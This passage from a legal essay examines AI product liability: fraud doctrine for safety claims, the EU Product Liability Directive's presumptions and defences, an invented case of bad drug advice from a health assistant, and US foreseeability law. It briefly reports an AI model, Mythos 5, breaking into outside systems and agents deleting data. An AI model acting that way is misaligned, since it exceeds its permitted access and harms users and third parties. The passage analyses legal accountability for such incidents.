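| A test gave a weak warning, within normal variation | Weak | Moderate, if the company claimed more certainty than the test gave it |
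| The company made a safety claim with no testing behind it | Moderate | Strong |
| The company knew of a flaw and left it out of a safety claim | Strong | Strong |

The prosecutions of GM and Toyota fit the last row. An untested claim is harder to classify as fraud, because the speaker may have sincerely believed it, as the tramway directors did. But many US courts also find fraud when speakers imply that they have a basis for a claim and know that they don't. Under that rule, "our tests show that this model is safe" would be fraudulent if there had been no tests, but "we think this model is safe" might not be.

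Weak warnings are common in AI development, because two training runs with the same recipe produce slightly different models. In a hypothetical example, a developer scores alignment out of 100, and repeated runs of one recipe vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. If a new version scores 1 point lower than the old one, that is weak evidence of a flaw, because two runs of the same recipe would produce a drop at least that large about 36% of the time. But a 1-point drop would be just as likely if the new recipe had made the model 2 points worse as if it had changed nothing, so a developer who sees this result still doesn't know whether the model is flawed.

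Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that had done slightly worse on alignment tests, by no more than the usual variation between runs. A fraud claim would have to concern what the company told people about the model, because choosing a version is not a statement. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that anyone there knew this version would break into outside systems. The company could honestly have reported that the two versions scored about the same, but those scores would not have justified saying that leaving out the alignment environments did no harm.

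Anthropic's statement of 30 July, which blamed the break-ins mainly on the test environment, falls between a weak warning and a claim made without enough testing. The company had not yet replayed the records when it published the explanation, but there is no sign that anyone disbelieved it at the time. The wording was comparative, and the company corrected it within six weeks, to its own disadvantage, which is nearly the opposite of what GM did. A deception claim would be somewhat stronger than a fraud claim, because the statement may have reassured customers more than the evidence justified, but an incident report is not much like an advertisement.

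If SB 53 covered the statement at all, the argument would be about whether the statement was reasonable. A company able to run replays arguably should have done so before naming a cause. But waiting until September would have kept the public from learning about the break-ins for six more weeks. Anthropic could have avoided most of the problem by publishing the facts in July and saying the cause was unknown.

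## How the European Union's product liability directive eases proof

Unlike fraud and deception law, which concern what a company said, product liability law concerns the product itself, so an injured person can win even if the maker told no lies and took every care. But they have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and few users could prove either about a language model. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes both easier to prove. It counts software as a product and covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026.

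### When and where the directive applies

An EU directive tells member states what their national laws must achieve. The new product liability directive replaces one from 1985, which still governs products released before 9 December 2026. The new directive originally applied only to products released after that date, so neither law would have covered products released on the day itself. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

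A chatbot's release date can be unclear because its maker keeps updating the chatbot. An update that substantially modifies a product makes it a new product, according to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that open the law) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). A large enough update could therefore bring an older model under the new rules.

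Most member states were still working on their laws to implement the directive in late summer 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and that Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

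If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a claimant there cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges must still interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the claimant may be able to sue the state for the delay.

### Which harms count

The directive compensates people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of harm. The table shows how it would apply to several examples, some from earlier cases, assuming that each happened in the EU and involved a newly released, defective product.

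| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user's death after conversations with a chatbot | Yes | Death and personal injury count |
| Depression diagnosed by a doctor | Yes | Medically recognised damage to psychological health counts |
| Distress without a diagnosis | No | The recitals require medical certification |
| Family photographs deleted by an agent, with no backup | Yes | Private data count |
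| PocketOS's deleted database | No | Companies cannot claim, and data used for work do not count |
| Savings lost through bad financial advice | No | Purely financial loss does not count |
| Antisemitic abuse from Grok | Not by itself | Discrimination alone does not count |

Hugging Face could not use the directive against OpenAI either, because it is a company. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people with claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Incidents with AI agents, some of them during testing, have revived the debate, as Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

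Members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing those rules back. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The comparison makes AI liability sound easier than it is, because a chatbot's failure is seldom as obvious as an explosion.

### An invented claim over medical advice

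Suppose Marta, who lives in Munich, takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. In 2027 she tells a health assistant on her phone that she takes warfarin and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. It replies that two weeks of ibuprofen will be fine. But the combination can cause serious bleeding, and ten days later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

A small company in Berlin operates the app with a model from a large American provider. The operator blames the model, but the provider blames the operator's system prompt, which told the assistant to keep its answers short and reassuring.

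Both companies might first argue that Marta is complaining about information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. They could cite the 2021 *Krone* case, in which an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her foot. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

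Marta would reply that the assistant is software that composed an answer to her question, whereas a newspaper column is fixed text. Her argument seems better, because the recitals name AI systems as products and describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". But no court has yet decided this question under the new directive.

### Showing that the assistant was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectations test that some US states have dropped. Courts consider how the maker presented the product, how people could be expected to use it and, for AI, its ability to keep learning. According to the recitals, a maker who designs a product that can behave unexpectedly remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

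A line in the app saying "not medical advice" would probably not protect the operator from liability, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and people will foreseeably ask a health assistant about drugs. It is harder to say how many mistakes the public should expect, since pharmacists also make errors and the directive sets no acceptable error rate. Marta's lawyers would probably point out that the leaflet in a box of ibuprofen warns about drugs like warfarin, so the assistant missed something basic.

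Marta might also benefit from another person's case. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that if pacemakers in a production series have an abnormal risk of failure, a court may treat every pacemaker in the series as defective without examining each one. The directive's recitals adopt this rule. It suits language models well because every copy of a version has the same weights. However, an earlier ruling about the model would help Marta less if the fault had appeared only with another operator's prompt.

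### Getting the companies' records

Once Marta has presented enough evidence, such as a screenshot and her hospital records, to make her claim plausible, the court must order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. The court could require the system prompt, the log of her conversation, the model version and any tests of drug advice. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read them. The companies can also ask for Marta's evidence, including her medical history.

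This is a large change in countries where courts have traditionally given claimants little access to a company's files. Judges can require a company to create a document by compiling or classifying evidence it already has, and to present it in a form people can understand.

That power probably does not extend to new experiments. Anthropic learned most about Mythos 5 by editing saved records and rerunning the model, which goes beyond compiling existing evidence. Marta may need a court-appointed expert to run such tests, who would need access to the same version of the model.

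### When the court presumes a defect or a causal link

Marta normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. In certain situations, the directive lets her rely on a presumption for the defect and the causal link. A presumption means the court accepts the point unless the other side disproves it.

| What the court presumes | When | In Marta's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
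| Defect | The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered | Applies if the operator refuses to hand over its prompt |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Possible if the app counts as a medical device and skipped required checks |
| Defect | The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | Doubtful, because a fluent wrong answer is unlike an exploding bottle |
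| Causal link | The product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect | Good prospects, since bleeding is the known danger of this drug combination |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and what she has to prove is likely | Available if the other routes fail |

The rule on obvious malfunctions resembles the malfunction doctrine in the Toyota litigation. The rule on safety requirements could have helped with another problem in that litigation, the missing record of software failures. Under the recitals, a product that lacks legally required logging is presumed defective. This presumption applies only where the law requires logs, which it will not do for every chatbot.

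The last row matters most for AI. A court can find excessive difficulty because the technology is complex, and machine learning is one example in the recitals. Marta must argue that proof is too difficult, but she does not have to explain how the model works or why its design makes the cause hard to find. She then has to show only that a defect, or its role in her injury, is likely.

Suppose the court decides that her injury is not typical enough for the ordinary presumption of a causal link. Suppose also, using invented figures, that ibuprofen multiplies the risk of a stomach bleed by 2.5 in people who take warfarin. By the formula for probability of causation, the chance that the ibuprofen caused her bleed is (2.5 − 1) / 2.5, or 60%. If there is also a 90% chance that a correct answer would have stopped her from taking ibuprofen, and the two probabilities are independent, the chance that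 the bad advice caused the bleed is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%.

German courts normally require close to practical certainty, so a 54% probability would usually fail. It might be enough under the new rule, although the directive does not define "likely" as a percentage. The rule would make less difference in Ireland, where civil claimants already need to show only that their claim is more likely than not to be true. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose a less demanding test for when proof is excessively difficult, which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

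The rule would not help everyone who blames a chatbot for a suicide. A family whose only evidence is a relative risk of 1.3 would fall far short of showing that a causal link is "likely", and would need evidence about the individual, such as a transcript.

### The companies' answers, and who pays

The companies can try to rebut any presumption. A pharmacy record might show that Marta had been taking ibuprofen for months before she asked, or a scan might reveal an ulcer that would have bled anyway. The log might show that she never mentioned warfarin, in which case the dispute would be over whether a safe assistant should have asked about other drugs. Testing the model 10,000 times without a bad answer would be a weaker rebuttal, because she has evidence that it gave her one.

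Even with every presumption in her favour, Marta must prove that she was injured and, in practice, that this assistant gave the advice and that she took the tablets. She does not have to divide the blame between the prompt and the model, because the operator is liable for the whole app, including a defective model that it built in. If the model was defective too, she can claim the full amount from either company, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other.

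The provider has a defense that the operator lacks, because a component's maker is not liable if it proves that the fault came from the design of the finished product or from the product maker's instructions. The provider could try to show that the model answers correctly without the operator's prompt. But a prompt and a model may each look harmless without the other, as in the invented figures for Grok. The companies might need replays to settle their dispute, but Marta could collect from the operator without waiting for the result.

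Her own carelessness, such as ignoring the warning in the ibuprofen leaflet, could reduce the award. The app's terms of service could not reduce it, because the directive forbids contract terms that limit liability towards an injured person.

### Flaws that nobody could have found

Under the development risk defence, a maker can escape liability for a defect by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it. The standard is the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, regardless of what anyone at the company knew or intended. In a 1997 case about the old directive, an adviser to the Court of Justice gave the example of a study published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European maker could not be expected to find.

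A company that never tested its model therefore cannot rely on not knowing about a flaw that a known test would have revealed. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 1,000 attempts. Asking it 10,000 times would almost certainly expose the flaw. If the rate were one in a million, the same test would have only about a 1% chance of exposing it, and a 95% chance would require about three million attempts. Such a test might be expensive, but the defence depends on what knowledge made possible, not on cost. The company's best argument would be that nobody had reason to try that question.

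Courts may also disagree about how precisely someone must be able to identify a flaw. In 2001 an English judge held that the defence did not apply to blood infected with hepatitis C, because doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus. It did not matter that, for a time, no test could show which bags were infected. On that reasoning, a provider that knows language models sometimes give bad medical advice could not use the defence merely because it had not foreseen the answer about ibuprofen. Fraud law would probably require more specific knowledge.

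The maker also has to show that the flaw stayed undiscoverable for as long as the product was under its control. This includes any time when it could still supply updates, so the period is long for online AI. If researchers publish a method for finding the flaw six months after release, and the maker can still update the product, the defence no longer covers that flaw. The defence should therefore be useful mainly for unexpected behaviour that nobody yet knows how to test for.

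Member states can keep existing laws that exclude the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland will keep its general exclusion, Germany excludes the defence for genetically engineered products, and Hungary limits it for medicines. A state can also add new exclusions for specific types of product, conceivably including medical chatbots, if they are proportionate and serve the public interest. It must first give the Commission up to six months to comment.

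### Foreseeability in US law

An injured American can usually claim under negligence, strict liability or both. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so the claimant must show that the company should have foreseen the danger. Strict liability, which California's highest court adopted for products in 1963, concerns the product, not the maker's care. The two differ less in design cases, because under the Restatement a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its "foreseeable risks of harm".

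Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that this is a particular problem for AI. Ordinary people are bad at predicting how a model will fail because they expect it to behave like a person. Developers could learn more by testing, but have little incentive to do so. Rane proposes that courts judge each party by how responsibly it acted on what it could learn about the system, and that regulators require developers to test models and share the results.

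The paradox holds for strange new behaviour but is weaker for Marta's injury. US courts generally ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened, and a company that sells a health assistant can foresee wrong answers about drugs.

Rane also discusses *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal 2019 crash in Florida involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla argued that the driver should have paid attention. The jury accepted much of this argument, although Rane writes that it found the argument unconvincing. In August 2025 it held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, so Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Under the EU directive, the driver's fault would not have reduced what Tesla owed the injured passer-by or the family of the one who died.

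The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. It would classify AI systems as products and allow claims against developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Operators would be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The bill would spare an American in Marta's position the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product, which the families suing OpenAI still face.

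The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee. It will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it becomes law first. Durbin is retiring from the Senate that day, so Hawley would need a new partner to reintroduce it with support from both parties.

### Objections to easier proof

Companies will sometimes pay for harm that their products did not cause. If the probability of causation is 60% in each case, about 40 of every 100 successful claimants would have had the same injury anyway. According to a lobbying entry published by the Bundestag (2026), the Federation of German Industries objects that the reform puts industry at a disadvantage and encourages abusive lawsuits. The federation wants courts to interpret the new rules narrowly and to protect trade secrets more strongly.

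But a rule strict enough to reject all 100 claims would leave about 60 people to bear the cost of injuries that the product did cause. It seems fairer to put the risk of error on the company, which has the logs and can spread the cost through its prices. That argument is weaker if the company can no longer check what happened, for example because it deleted the conversation under a privacy policy or retired the model. The company then has no realistic way to challenge the presumption, which makes it close to automatic liability.

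The burden on small developers is a more serious concern. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, drew attention to the costs for manufacturers, especially component makers. Januschewsky, who is about to test a first app with outside users, thinks the directive will matter more than the EU's AI Act to small software firms.

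The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A larger company that uses a small software firm's code can also agree not to seek repayment from that firm after a claim. Neither rule would help the operator in Marta's case, a small company that built a much larger company's model into its app. It could have to pay the full amount for a flaw it could not inspect, then try to recover the money from a provider whose contract may limit such claims. Insurance could cover some of this, but insurers may charge a lot while nobody knows how often models fail. Still, the operator's small size does not make Marta's injury less serious.

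A third objection is that engineers may learn little from a case decided on presumptions. A court could find that Marta's assistant was probably defective without determining whether the developer should change the prompt, retrain the model or add a check for drug interactions. The *Bookout* verdict against Toyota also did not specify what to fix. The EU will publish final appeal judgments in a public database, but that will not help engineers much if the judgments do not identify the fault.

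Liability gives companies a reason to find the fault themselves. A provider that can show by replay that the operator's prompt caused the bad answer may avoid paying, and an operator facing repeated claims has reason to test its app. These incentives are useful but unreliable, because many cases will settle and the companies can keep what they learn private. An investigator like the NTSB would publish its findings for everyone who builds similar systems, but the directive does not create one for AI.
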